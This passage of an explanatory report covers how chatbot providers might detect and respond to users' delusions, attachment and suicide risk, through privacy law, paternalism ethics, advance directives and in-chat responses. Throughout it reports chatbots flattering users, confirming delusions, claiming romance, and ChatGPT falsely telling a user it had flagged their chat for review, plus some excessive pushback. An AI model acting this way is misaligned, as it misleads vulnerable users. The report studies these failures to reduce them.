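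This protection removes a lot of detail. The table shows the total ε for all the steps and how many topics from ordinary summaries remained.

| Total ε | Topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at an ε of 5, the strictest setting, one conversation can make a result up to 148 times as likely. The guarantee also applies to each conversation, not to each person. If someone has 20 conversations in the data, their combined ε is about 100, which gives no meaningful protection. Liu and colleagues leave protection for whole users as an open problem.

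Urania resisted the *CLIOPATRA* attack better than Clio did. With Claude models, the attacker's confident guesses were right 100% of the time against Clio and 48% of the time against Urania with an ε of 25. This is not an independent comparison, because Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both the Urania and *CLIOPATRA* papers. Google has since used Urania on real prompts, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026). The paper claims the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. That is too strong, because differential privacy only limits probabilities, and the limit depends on ε.

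For rare harms, a provider would do better to decide in advance what to count and publish the totals with noise added. Adding or subtracting ten barely changes a count of 840,000 people. The provider can reserve summaries for patterns that many thousands of people share.

### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exemption applies. European courts interpret "health" broadly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) describes a ruling that even orders for non-prescription medicines are health data. Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight* explains that data also counts as sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive trait from it, such as sexual orientation from a partner's name. A score for possible psychosis reveals more about health than a pharmacy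 order does, so it is almost certainly health data too. The prohibition also covers political opinions, religious beliefs and sex lives, which companies would often have to examine to detect radicalization, prophetic delusions or romantic attachment.

One exemption is explicit consent, but it works poorly for detecting delusion, because a user who agreed while well could withdraw consent once the chatbot had convinced him that the company was persecuting him. Another is substantial public interest, which requires a basis in law and safeguards for the people affected.

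Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In the leading case, *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the EU's highest court (CJEU) ruled on the German credit agency SCHUFA, which predicted whether people would repay loans by comparing them with similar people. A chatbot provider would score users in the same way, by their resemblance to earlier cases. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only prepared scores and lenders made the decisions. According to IAPP's *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the court held that SCHUFA itself was making automated decisions.

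Article 22 probably applies to an automatic suspension or report to the police, but a chatbot that adds a suggestion about sleep to its reply probably does not affect anyone significantly enough. The rule may still apply if a human reviewer approves nearly every flag, since the score would then effectively determine the outcome. When an automated decision uses health data, the provider needs safeguards and either explicit consent or a public-interest law. The GDPR's preamble says such decisions should not concern children, although a provider may be especially worried about child users.

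These rules may change. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the European Commission has proposed rewording Article 22. The EU's data protection authorities, however, want to keep the basic prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

The EU's AI Act adds few restrictions on analysing typed conversations. It bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, but only if they use biometric data such as a voice or face. Official guidelines exclude inferences from written text, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains. Outside those settings, a detector that analysed the sound of a user's voice would be high-risk, so it would face extra duties but not a ban. In May 2026, the EU agreed a new timetable for the high-risk rules, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital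 Omnibus on AI* (2026).

In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. It usually doesn't cover a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public. HIPAA protects a psychiatrist's note that a patient hears voices, but usually not a chat log in which the patient says the same thing. Some states protect some of the health data that HIPAA doesn't. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, covers health information that companies infer from other data.

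### After the provider stores a flag

A stored flag can be used for purposes unrelated to helping the user. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports that between January and June 2026 governments made 620 requests for non-content data, 146 for content and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with more than a billion users. The counts do not show how many requests OpenAI granted, or whether any covered safety flags.

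Flags could make new kinds of requests possible. An agency that wants to find people with violent thoughts could ask for a list of every flagged user in a city, instead of having to name an account or ask the company to search everyone's conversations. By the earlier estimate for violence at 99.9% specificity, more than 99% of the people on that list would have been flagged by mistake.

Providers can best protect users' privacy by keeping less data. The GDPR requires companies to collect only the data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. A cusum can run on a user's average, standard deviation and running total, so the provider could delete each week's measurements after updating those three figures. OpenAI similarly limits how long it keeps safety summaries. But a user who wants to challenge a flag, or a researcher who wants to test the detector, may need the deleted data.

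Human review makes it hard to limit staff access. A company can restrict account-linked results to a few people, as Anthropic does with Clio, if it only investigates occasionally. But reviewing every psychosis flag, as in the earlier example, would require about 680 full-time reviewers for 100 million users, all of them reading some of the most private conversations on the service.

Flags would also be valuable to other businesses. An advertiser could use a loneliness score to sell companion apps to the people most likely to become dependent on them, and a life insurer could use a suicide score to set prices or refuse cover. The GDPR makes this difficult, because a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Where no such law applies, users may have to rely on the provider's privacy policy. A provider that scores people for their safety should therefore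 promise in its contract with them never to use the scores for advertising or sell them to insurers.

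## When it is justified to intervene for an adult's own good

Suppose a provider has good evidence that an adult user is losing touch with reality, or that she has given up her friends for a companion app. If she hasn't asked for help, the provider still has to decide whether it may intervene.

Philosophers call it paternalism to interfere with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, has three conditions:

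1. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is the belief that it will make the person better off or serve their interests.

A provider that locks a user out at night so that she will sleep meets all three conditions. A reply suggesting that she go to bed probably fails the first, since she can ignore it. Secretly making her companion chatbot less affectionate meets the second even if she never objects, because she can't consent to a change she doesn't know about. A provider that closes her account to avoid a lawsuit may have a good reason, but it fails the third because it isn't acting for her sake.

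### Mill and Feinberg

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic case against paternalism, John Stuart Mill argued that society may advise or persuade adults for their own good, but may punish them only for conduct that harms others. He imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if harm is possible rather than certain, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

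A provider's flag indicates only a possible danger. The illustrative psychosis detector with 99.9% specificity was correct for 38.7% of the users it flagged, and a spiral that lasts for weeks usually leaves time for a warning. So by Mill's rule, the provider should normally only warn the user.

Mill made exceptions for children, for the delirious and for people in a state of "excitement or absorption incompatible with the full use of the reflecting faculty". The last exception might describe Allan Brooks at the height of his spiral. But a novelist near a deadline can be just as absorbed, so a provider would also need evidence that the user can no longer weigh reasons.

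The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed these exceptions into a position called soft paternalism. In a passage quoted in *Mill versus Paternalism*, he allows the state to prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily while it finds out whether their conduct is voluntary. A soft paternalist would stop the man at the bridge to check that he knew about the danger and let him go on if he did, while a hard paternalist might still hold him back.

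Feinberg did not think that a large benefit could justify overriding a voluntary choice. According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), he held that a competent person's authority over her own life is all or nothing, no matter how great the harm or how slight the coercion. By contrast, *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) defends restricting some substantially autonomous choices.

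This dispute affects the earlier rule for acting on a flag, p > F / (F + M). If Feinberg is right, then for any response that takes a choice away, p must be the probability that the user's choice is impaired, not just that she has symptoms. If half of the correctly flagged users could still decide for themselves whether to keep chatting, p would fall from 38.7% to about 19%.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, and restricting an account is less severe than imprisonment. The user can also go to a competitor, though she usually can't take a companion and its memories with her. A provider therefore has more freedom to intervene than a state does. Soft paternalism is still a sensible default for providers, because they know much less about the user than a doctor would and have their own interests to protect.

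### Delusion, attachment and violence

Delusion is the strongest ground for paternalism, because people with delusions take them for reality, as the psychiatrist MacCabe told Time. But a delusion doesn't impair every decision. A man who believes he has found a world-changing formula may still choose a doctor sensibly. The case for intervening depends on whether the false belief is driving the decision that could harm him.

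Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Some paternalists would restrain a man who jumps from a window because he expects to float, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A user who closes his business because a chatbot has wrongly convinced him that his formula will make him rich is making a mistake about facts, while one who closes it because he would rather do mathematics is choosing how to live.

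Correcting a false claim may not be paternalistic. When ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation for human review, OpenAI could have corrected the claim without restricting him. Mill defended warning labels on poison because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. The case for a correction is even stronger when the company's own product made the false claim.

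Emotional attachment usually leaves a person's ability to choose intact. Someone who spends her evenings with a companion app generally knows that she is not spending them with friends. Mill treated a voluntary choice as evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable. That evidence is weaker if she has repeatedly tried and failed to cut down. A provider that helps her cut down is then serving a goal she already has, and it can ask her whether she wants to cut down.

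Planned violence threatens other people, so stopping it requires no paternalist argument. Dworkin's *Paternalism* splits Mill's principle into the claim that preventing harm to others can justify compulsion and the claim that a person's own good never can. Dworkin assumes that almost everyone accepts the first. Mill wrote that anyone who sees a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in. But he warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom could make some crime easier. For violence, the difficult questions are therefore how strong the evidence must be and whom to tell, including whether the law requires a warning to the intended victim.

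Suicide mainly concerns the person's own good, but even a soft paternalist can support a brief intervention. One argument is that people who know they are prone to depression would agree in advance to short-term measures to find out whether a suicidal wish comes from illness.

### The case for leaving adults alone

People are legally free to believe that a chatbot is conscious or that they are prophets, and to prefer a companion app to a spouse. Many value these relationships highly. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 users recruited from Replika communities on Reddit. On average, the users felt closer to their companion than to a close friend and found the relationship more satisfying and supportive. They rated only their relationship with a close family member higher.

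Such enthusiasts don't represent all users, and feeling close to a companion doesn't prove that it is good for the user. De Freitas and colleagues cite studies in which Replika users reported less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts, but the earlier 21-day trial found no overall effect on loneliness. Still, people value these relationships, and that matters when deciding whether paternalism is justified. A provider needs more than doubts about the benefits to justify overriding their judgment.

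A mistaken label can itself do harm. In *AI Psychosis or Friendship?*, Blease accepts that some conversations with AI raise real psychiatric concerns but questions how people apply the term "AI psychosis" to human relationships with AI. A healthy woman whose provider treats her affection for a chatbot as a symptom may start to doubt her own mind, or hide the relationship from friends who could tell her if it became harmful.

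The company is also a poor judge of what is good for her. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* argues that developers optimize models partly for engagement, which favours replies that keep people talking rather than the most appropriate ones. When De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika, it charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that let users make the companion a partner or spouse. A company with such a product profits from not intervening when a subscriber is dependent. It also has a legal motive to cut off a user whose messages might appear in court, even if that leaves her worse off.

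### When Replika changed its companions

Interfering with a relationship can cause harm even when the relationship is unhealthy. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without telling them first. Chatbots that had returned their users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". The case shows how a sudden change can harm adult users, although the company was responding to a regulator and not acting for those users' own good.

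De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts in Replika forums on Reddit from January and February 2023:

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts containing mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

Negative posts did not increase in the same way at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023, so a seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is unlikely to explain the increase. The mental health figures are weaker evidence. They come from a word list that included phrases such as "I feel alone", and when two of the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly described such struggles. But 32 of the 100 blamed them on changes to the companion. The posts don't show how many users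 suffered, because people who didn't mind the change had less reason to write.

In March, Replika let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version. To test whether such an option helps, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In some scenarios, the companion became cold and rejected them. Participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, apparently on a 100-point scale.

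| Imagined update | No way back | Option to restore the original |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion becomes cold | 51 | 39 |

The option to restore the companion reduced the loss but did not remove it. When nothing had changed, offering it made people mourn more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden change. In another experiment, even an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. People may react more or less strongly to a real update than they expect.

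A provider that makes a chatbot less flattering for an attached user should therefore expect her to feel some grief, even if the new version is better for her. It can reduce the shock by announcing the change and introducing it gradually. The option to return to the old version is harder to offer if that version was reinforcing a delusion, because the harm would resume.

### Why doing nothing is not neutral

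Defenders of intervention can reply that the provider already shapes the relationship by deciding whether a companion flirts, remembers yesterday's argument or asks the user to stay. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar point about how choices are presented. A cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well put the healthy food there. They call this a nudge, a way of presenting choices that predictably influences people without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives.

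The argument is persuasive for design choices that apply to every user. A company that trained its chatbot to flatter people can't object that training it to flatter them less would interfere with their choices. But the argument doesn't by itself justify treating one user differently because of an inference about her mind.

Mill's discussion of people who profit from others' vices supports the same conclusion. He was unsure whether the law should punish someone for running a gambling house when gambling was legal. But he thought that alcohol sellers' interest in promoting excessive drinking justified restricting them and requiring guarantees from them. By analogy, society could limit how a companion app encourages dependence without limiting how much an adult uses it.

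Another reply is that people may later regret what they approved of at the time. Users rated some harmful Claude conversations highly, which suggests that approval in the moment is weak evidence that a conversation was good for someone. But later regret doesn't prove that the choice was involuntary, since people also regret marriages and careers they chose freely. A provider also can't know which users will regret which choices.

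One defence of a light response, such as a question or a reminder, and the easiest to accept, is that it leaves the user free to carry on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of nudges also describe them as steering people towards goals they already hold. A suggestion that a user see more of her friends fits that description only if she wants to. Repeated interruptions can also become a restriction. Mill thought that taxing alcohol just to discourage drinking differed from banning it "only in degree", and a chatbot that demands a break every ten minutes is similar.

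### Deciding in advance

The conflict between a user's welfare and her choices is easier to resolve if she has said, while well, what should happen when she becomes ill. Psychiatry uses advance directives for this. Most record a patient's preferences about treatment. As *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains, one type, the self-binding directive, lets a patient consent in advance to involuntary treatment, and she cannot revoke it during the kind of crisis it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

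Many people who might use self-binding directives support them. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 565 people in the UK who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% endorsed the directives, most of them explaining that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected them, many because they considered their thinking valid even when unwell or saw a threat to their rights. Support among all patients may be lower, because only about 6% of the people invited completed the survey and its question began by saying that "some people" thought such a directive was a good idea.

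Mill would not have enforced a contract in which a man sold himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give up all future freedom. Someone who signs a self-binding directive also gives up some freedom, but only for a limited time and in order to recover the ability to choose.

*Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022) reports a French trial of the more common kind of directive. The trial followed 394 people with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder who had recently been in hospital against their will. Half were offered help from a peer worker, someone with their own experience of mental illness, to write a directive. Over the next year, 27.0% of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group.

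The number of people admitted to a psychiatric hospital for any reason differed much less, at 70 in the directive group and 79 in the control group, so the main benefit may have been that more people went in voluntarily. The document itself can't easily account for the whole effect. Only 107 of the 196 people in the directive group completed one, and only 29 used it in a crisis. At the control group's rate, about 25 more people in the directive group would have been admitted compulsorily. To explain that difference alone, the document would have to have prevented a compulsory admission for nearly everyone who used it. Talking to a peer worker and thinking about early warning signs probably helped too.

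*Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the idea to chatbots through "digital advance statements" that build a person's relapse plan into how the AI behaves. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes an earlier version of the proposal, which would include themes from the person's past delusions, early warning signs, permission for the chatbot to intervene gently, and a message from the person to their future self. Shah and Morrin suggest that doctors also explore a plan with patients to restrict chatbot access during acute psychosis.

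Such plans could make flags more accurate as well as easier to justify. Suppose 1% of the people who have written one are relapsing in a given week, while 0.07% of all users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would then have a precision of about 90% among people with plans, compared with 38.7% among all users. Its specificity would probably be lower among people with plans, because those who are well may discuss their old delusions. Even with 99% specificity, nearly half the flags would be correct.

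The provider would still need a rule for when the plan takes effect. Gergel and colleagues describe a similar difficulty as the main concern about self-binding directives. These directives work best early in an episode, when it is hardest to be sure that the person can no longer decide. A user who cancels her plan at 3 a.m. may be relapsing or may have changed her mind. If the plan only allows the chatbot to ask questions or show her own message, a mistake does little harm. A plan that locks her account should name someone she trusts, such as her psychiatrist, who can confirm that it applies.

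Many people will not have consented in advance. Brooks had no history of mental illness, so he had little reason to write a relapse plan. A provider could offer everyone a simpler version, such as a setting that makes the chatbot say something if the user has been writing past midnight for a week.

### Users under 18

Mill did not apply his principle to children. Anyone who wants to interfere with an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so, but when the person is a child, those who object to protection have to justify their objection. A provider can therefore limit a 14-year-old's romantic role play without showing that the child is deluded or unable to choose. A child's emotional reliance on a chatbot can also justify limits, though an adult's is usually their own business.

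Karthik Sarma, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests in MDLinx's *AI-induced psychosis* that companies might use warning signs in chat logs to restrict access or, for children, alert parents. A provider should still consider age and maturity. A 17-year-old has a stronger claim to privacy than a 12-year-old, and suddenly losing a companion could hurt either.

When age prediction mistakes an adult for a teenager, she is no longer presumed to have the right to run her own life, so adults should be able to remove the limits for suspected minors easily. Replika's experience is a warning, because its response to concerns about minors also took a feature away from adults.

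### A test for providers

Feinberg's view, according to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, is that preventing self-harm is always a good reason to interfere if the choice is less than substantially voluntary. A good reason is not always enough, because the interference may fail or do more damage than the harm. Before restricting an adult for her own good, a provider could ask:

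1. Is there evidence that her choice is impaired? An odd belief or long hours are not enough. Better evidence would be that she is about to act on something false the chatbot told her, has written that she hasn't slept for days, or shows the warning signs listed in her own plan.
2. How severe is the harm, and how likely is it without a response?
3. Can she recover from the harm, and can the provider undo its response? Lost savings may be gone for good, but so may a deleted companion.
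4. Is there a less intrusive response that would probably work? If the provider is unsure whether she can choose, it should prefer a response that helps it find out. A few questions might do that, whereas a 24-hour lockout would not.
5. Will she know what the provider has done and why, and can she appeal to a person?

Here is how the test might apply to four adults:

| User | Evidence of impaired choice | What the test supports |
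|---|---|---|
| Believes he has found a revolutionary formula and relies on the chatbot's false claims | Some, because he lacks accurate information | Correcting the claims, but not restricting the account |
| Spends every evening with a companion, sees friends less and is content | None | Nothing beyond what every user gets |
| Has not slept for four nights and plans to stop an antipsychotic because the chatbot approved | Strong | Urging her to contact her doctor, with a short restriction if milder steps fail |
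| Shows warning signs listed in her own advance plan | Strong, if the signs match | Following the plan |

Appeals need particular care when the provider suspects delusion, because a healthy user may defend an unusual belief as firmly as a deluded user would. The reviewer should not make the user renounce the belief to get the account back. It would be fairer to ask whether the user can describe the risk the provider is worried about, consider that she might be wrong, and explain what she would do if she were. Someone who isn't responsible for revenue or lawsuits should decide the appeal, and the restriction should end on a fixed date unless that person finds new grounds to renew it.

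## Responding inside the conversation

A provider can respond to a worrying conversation without telling anyone outside it. The responses range from a change that every user gets to shutting one user out, and mistakes generally cost more further down this list:

| Response | What it costs a healthy user | Certainty needed about that user |
|---|---|---|
| Better replies for everyone | A slightly less warm chatbot | None |
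| More careful replies | A caution that seems out of place | Low |
| A question or break reminder | A few seconds | Low |
| A helpline banner | Brief irritation or embarrassment | Low |
| A switch to another model | The style of chatbot they chose and may pay for | Moderate |
| A limit on memory or role play | A long-running story, or a companion's memories | High |
| An ended chat or paused account | Their work, and perhaps their main source of support | Very high |

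The last column follows the earlier rule for acting on a flag, under which a costlier mistake requires a higher probability.

### Changing the chatbot for everyone

A provider can measure how often its chatbot flatters people, endorses delusions or claims to be sentient, and retrain it to do these things less. This doesn't require deciding which users are in trouble, so it also reaches those a detector would have missed. OpenAI did part of this in 2025 after an update made ChatGPT too agreeable. It withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback from users.

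*DelusionEval*, published in August 2026, tests how well newer models avoid these behaviors. Moore and colleagues took 589 passages, most about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had GPT-5.1 score the model's reply for 16 behaviors. They then discarded the reply and went on to the next real message, so every model replied to the same conversations.

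| Behavior | Original conversations | GPT-4o, run again | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional content | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Sycophancy | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Romance, friendship and similar claims | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Facilitating harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

Comparing newer models with the original column overstates every model's improvement. The team chose these passages because the chatbot had behaved badly in them, and GPT-4o did much better on a second run even though it had written most of the original replies. The fall from 50.3% to 15.6% is therefore a fairer measure of progress on delusional content, and it is still large.

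Other models did worse, with delusional content rates of 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. Newer and larger models were not reliably better. GPT-4o had a higher rate of delusional content than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%), and Claude Opus 4.7 expressed attachment to the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can also do well on one measure and badly on another. The small Qwen3.5-9B was the least sycophantic model tested, but it discouraged harm only 5% of the time, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

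When the team added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A provider that tests only short chats will miss this increase. OpenAI had described the same weakness in *Helping people when they need it most*, where it wrote that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows.

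The exact rates deserve some caution. *DelusionEval* takes the kappa of 0.566 for its scoring method from the earlier Stanford-led study, in which Gemini did the scoring. The test also leaves out memory between conversations, and companies have released newer models since.

Retraining also has a drawback, because users may dislike a chatbot that contradicts them. In December 2025 Anthropic reported a test in which its models had to continue old conversations where Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them and Opus 4.5 in only 10%. Anthropic had not selected only bad conversations, so some may have needed no correction. But it attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasized pushback. Testers sometimes found Haiku's pushback excessive, and Anthropic had reduced that tendency in Opus.

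### Why accurate replies and warnings are not enough

Two simpler fixes, applied to all users, would be to stop the chatbot from inventing facts and to warn users that it flatters them. Chandra and colleagues tested both in their model of a perfectly rational user, who changes her beliefs exactly as much as the evidence warrants.

She begins undecided between a true claim and a false one and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices one of the claims, choosing the false one with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot has two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true claim and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. As in the earlier flu shot example, the chatbot reports one of them at random when it replies impartially, and picks or invents whatever best supports the claim she voiced when it replies sycophantically. A catastrophic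 spiral means she becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim.

If she trusts the chatbot, each fact changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4). To become 99% confident in the falsehood, which means odds of 99 to 1, she needs 12 more facts for it than against it, because 1.5^11 is about 86 and 1.5^12 is about 130. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of conversations with one that is always sycophantic and free to invent facts, depending on which claim she voices first.

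Now suppose that the chatbot may report only true facts. When she voices the false claim, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. An impartial reply would support it only 40% of the time. So once she leans heavily towards the falsehood and voices it in nearly every round, a sycophantic chatbot can move her further from the truth without ever saying anything untrue. If only a share π of its replies are sycophantic, the chance that a reply supports her false belief is:

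0.40 + 0.24 × π

This passes 50% when π is above about 42%. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that puts π at 50% to 70% for leading models. Banning the chatbot from inventing facts still helps, because it sometimes has no suitable fact to offer. The simulations showed fewer spirals with the ban than without it.

In the other test, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that the user learned to ignore it. Combining the two fixes didn't eliminate the problem either. For a user who had been warned, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder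 to recognize as flattery.

The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult, so the model is little help in estimating how often real people spiral. It does explain why suspecting flattery may not be enough to stop a spiral. Allan Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was trapped in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them but kept talking to it. The more direct remedy is to lower π by training the chatbot to mention the evidence against a user's view as readily as the evidence for it.

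### More careful replies to a flagged user

A chatbot can reply more carefully to someone who already shows signs of delusion. Psychiatrists try to acknowledge a patient's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it. In an example from OpenAI, a user writes that planes are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot acknowledges the fear, tells the user that "no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", and suggests contacting a doctor or a friend.

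*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models direct distressed users to professional or social support. The researchers based 30 invented people on 40 reported cases and had a language model play each of them in 16-turn conversations. Each person appeared in two versions, one distressed and deluded, the other only distressed. In the last four turns, both versions disclosed something dangerous, such as suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt someone. The researchers ran 4,200 of these conversations across the six models they tested.

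The models detected distress about equally well in both versions. When asked to assess it in the last four turns, they recorded moderate distress in at least 93.6% of turns without delusion and at least 88.1% with it. But some acted on it much less often when the user was deluded. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users who were distressed but not deluded to support in 37.2% of those turns, compared with 8.3% for deluded users.

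That factor is the worst result and does not apply to every chatbot. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 intervened more often when the user was deluded, and they confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of turns. Three smaller open models confirmed them in 53% to 61% of turns. The problem therefore matters most for services built on models like these three.

The team tried several remedies on the four open models:

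- **Assessing distress first.** In conversations without delusion, this cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 of their earlier level. With delusion, the figure was 0.36 × 2.69, or 0.97, so the benefit almost disappeared. The paper's abstract says the method "backfires", which is too strong, since harm did not rise and the method made referrals to support more likely overall.
- **Assessing delusion first and then writing guidance for the reply.** This was the only remedy that significantly reduced agreement with delusions. Interventions still did not return to the level for users who were only distressed.
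- **A fixed safety instruction for every conversation.** This raised the odds of an intervention by 71%, compared with 91% for the delusion assessment with guidance. Its effect on agreement with delusions was not statistically significant.

The second remedy relies on the model recognizing delusion, which small models did badly. OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly marked 62% of the turns in which the user was only distressed. A provider could instead use its own detector, which can draw on weeks of conversation and on comparisons with other users. Nobody in this study tested the remedy with such a detector, but it is probably the best use for a weak flag because a false alarm does very little harm. For example, a novelist might get an unnecessary reminder that her conspiracy is fictional.

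In the delusional conversations, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premise tended to be followed by fewer interventions (a correlation of −0.44). In the other conversations, the correlation was slightly positive. If accepting the premise makes later intervention harder, a provider should switch to careful replies early, while it is still quite unsure.

The notes a chatbot carries between chats may need similar care. When the researchers asked models to summarize the conversation before replying, the models became less likely to intervene, perhaps because the summary repeated the delusion. OpenAI's safety summaries may avoid this problem because they are meant to record only facts about danger.

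### Questions, reminders and banners

A question interrupts the user, but the answer can inform the provider. Someone who has written all night might be on a night shift, so the chatbot can ask when they last slept. In the MIT trial, people's answers about dependence after the first week predicted their later dependence much better than their hours of use did. Asking therefore makes sense even when most flags are false, as long as the chatbot accepts an ordinary answer and doesn't keep asking.

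A break reminder doesn't need a flag, because a timer can trigger it. ChatGPT shows reminders during long sessions. A timer set to three hours would have gone off four or five times a day for Brooks, who averaged about 14 hours a day for three weeks. It might never go off for someone who opens a companion app for 20 minutes at a time throughout the day. Brooks might also have ignored the reminders, because he thought the world's technology was in imminent danger.

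Anthropic uses a banner to respond to conversations about suicide and self-harm. A classifier scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction about suicide. When it finds either, the site shows a banner with helplines for the user's country. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner may also offer a short safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes mental health tools. Users can dismiss the banner, and ignoring it does not affect their account. Neither the helplines nor Koko receives the conversation.

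Anthropic says it would rather offer help to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. That is reasonable when an unneeded offer does so little harm. The banner also doesn't reappear for about two hours, so a novelist who wrote about suicide for eight hours would see it perhaps four times.

As evidence, Anthropic cites studies in which crisis counseling reduced distress among people who contacted a helpline. The effect of a banner also depends on how many people contact a helpline because they saw it, and Anthropic gives no figures for that. Banners are a poor fit for delusion, because a man who believes he has made a great discovery has no reason to call a crisis line.

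### What California and New York require

Two American states require some of these responses from companion chatbots. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to crisis services. A related section, *Notifications* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The rules took effect in November 2025. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users cannot sue under the law.

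California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, requires operators to have and publish a protocol for suicidal users that includes referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that the user should take a break. The operator must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. For other users, the operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Unlike New York's law, SB 243 provides civil remedies, according to AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025).

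Late amendments to SB 243 removed the three-hour reminders for users not known to be minors and replaced outside audits with the companies' own reports, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Some supporters then withdrew their backing.

From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, since it could rise because a company's users are worse off, because its detector is more sensitive or because it raises more false alarms. Operators must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* notes that the law doesn't specify any.

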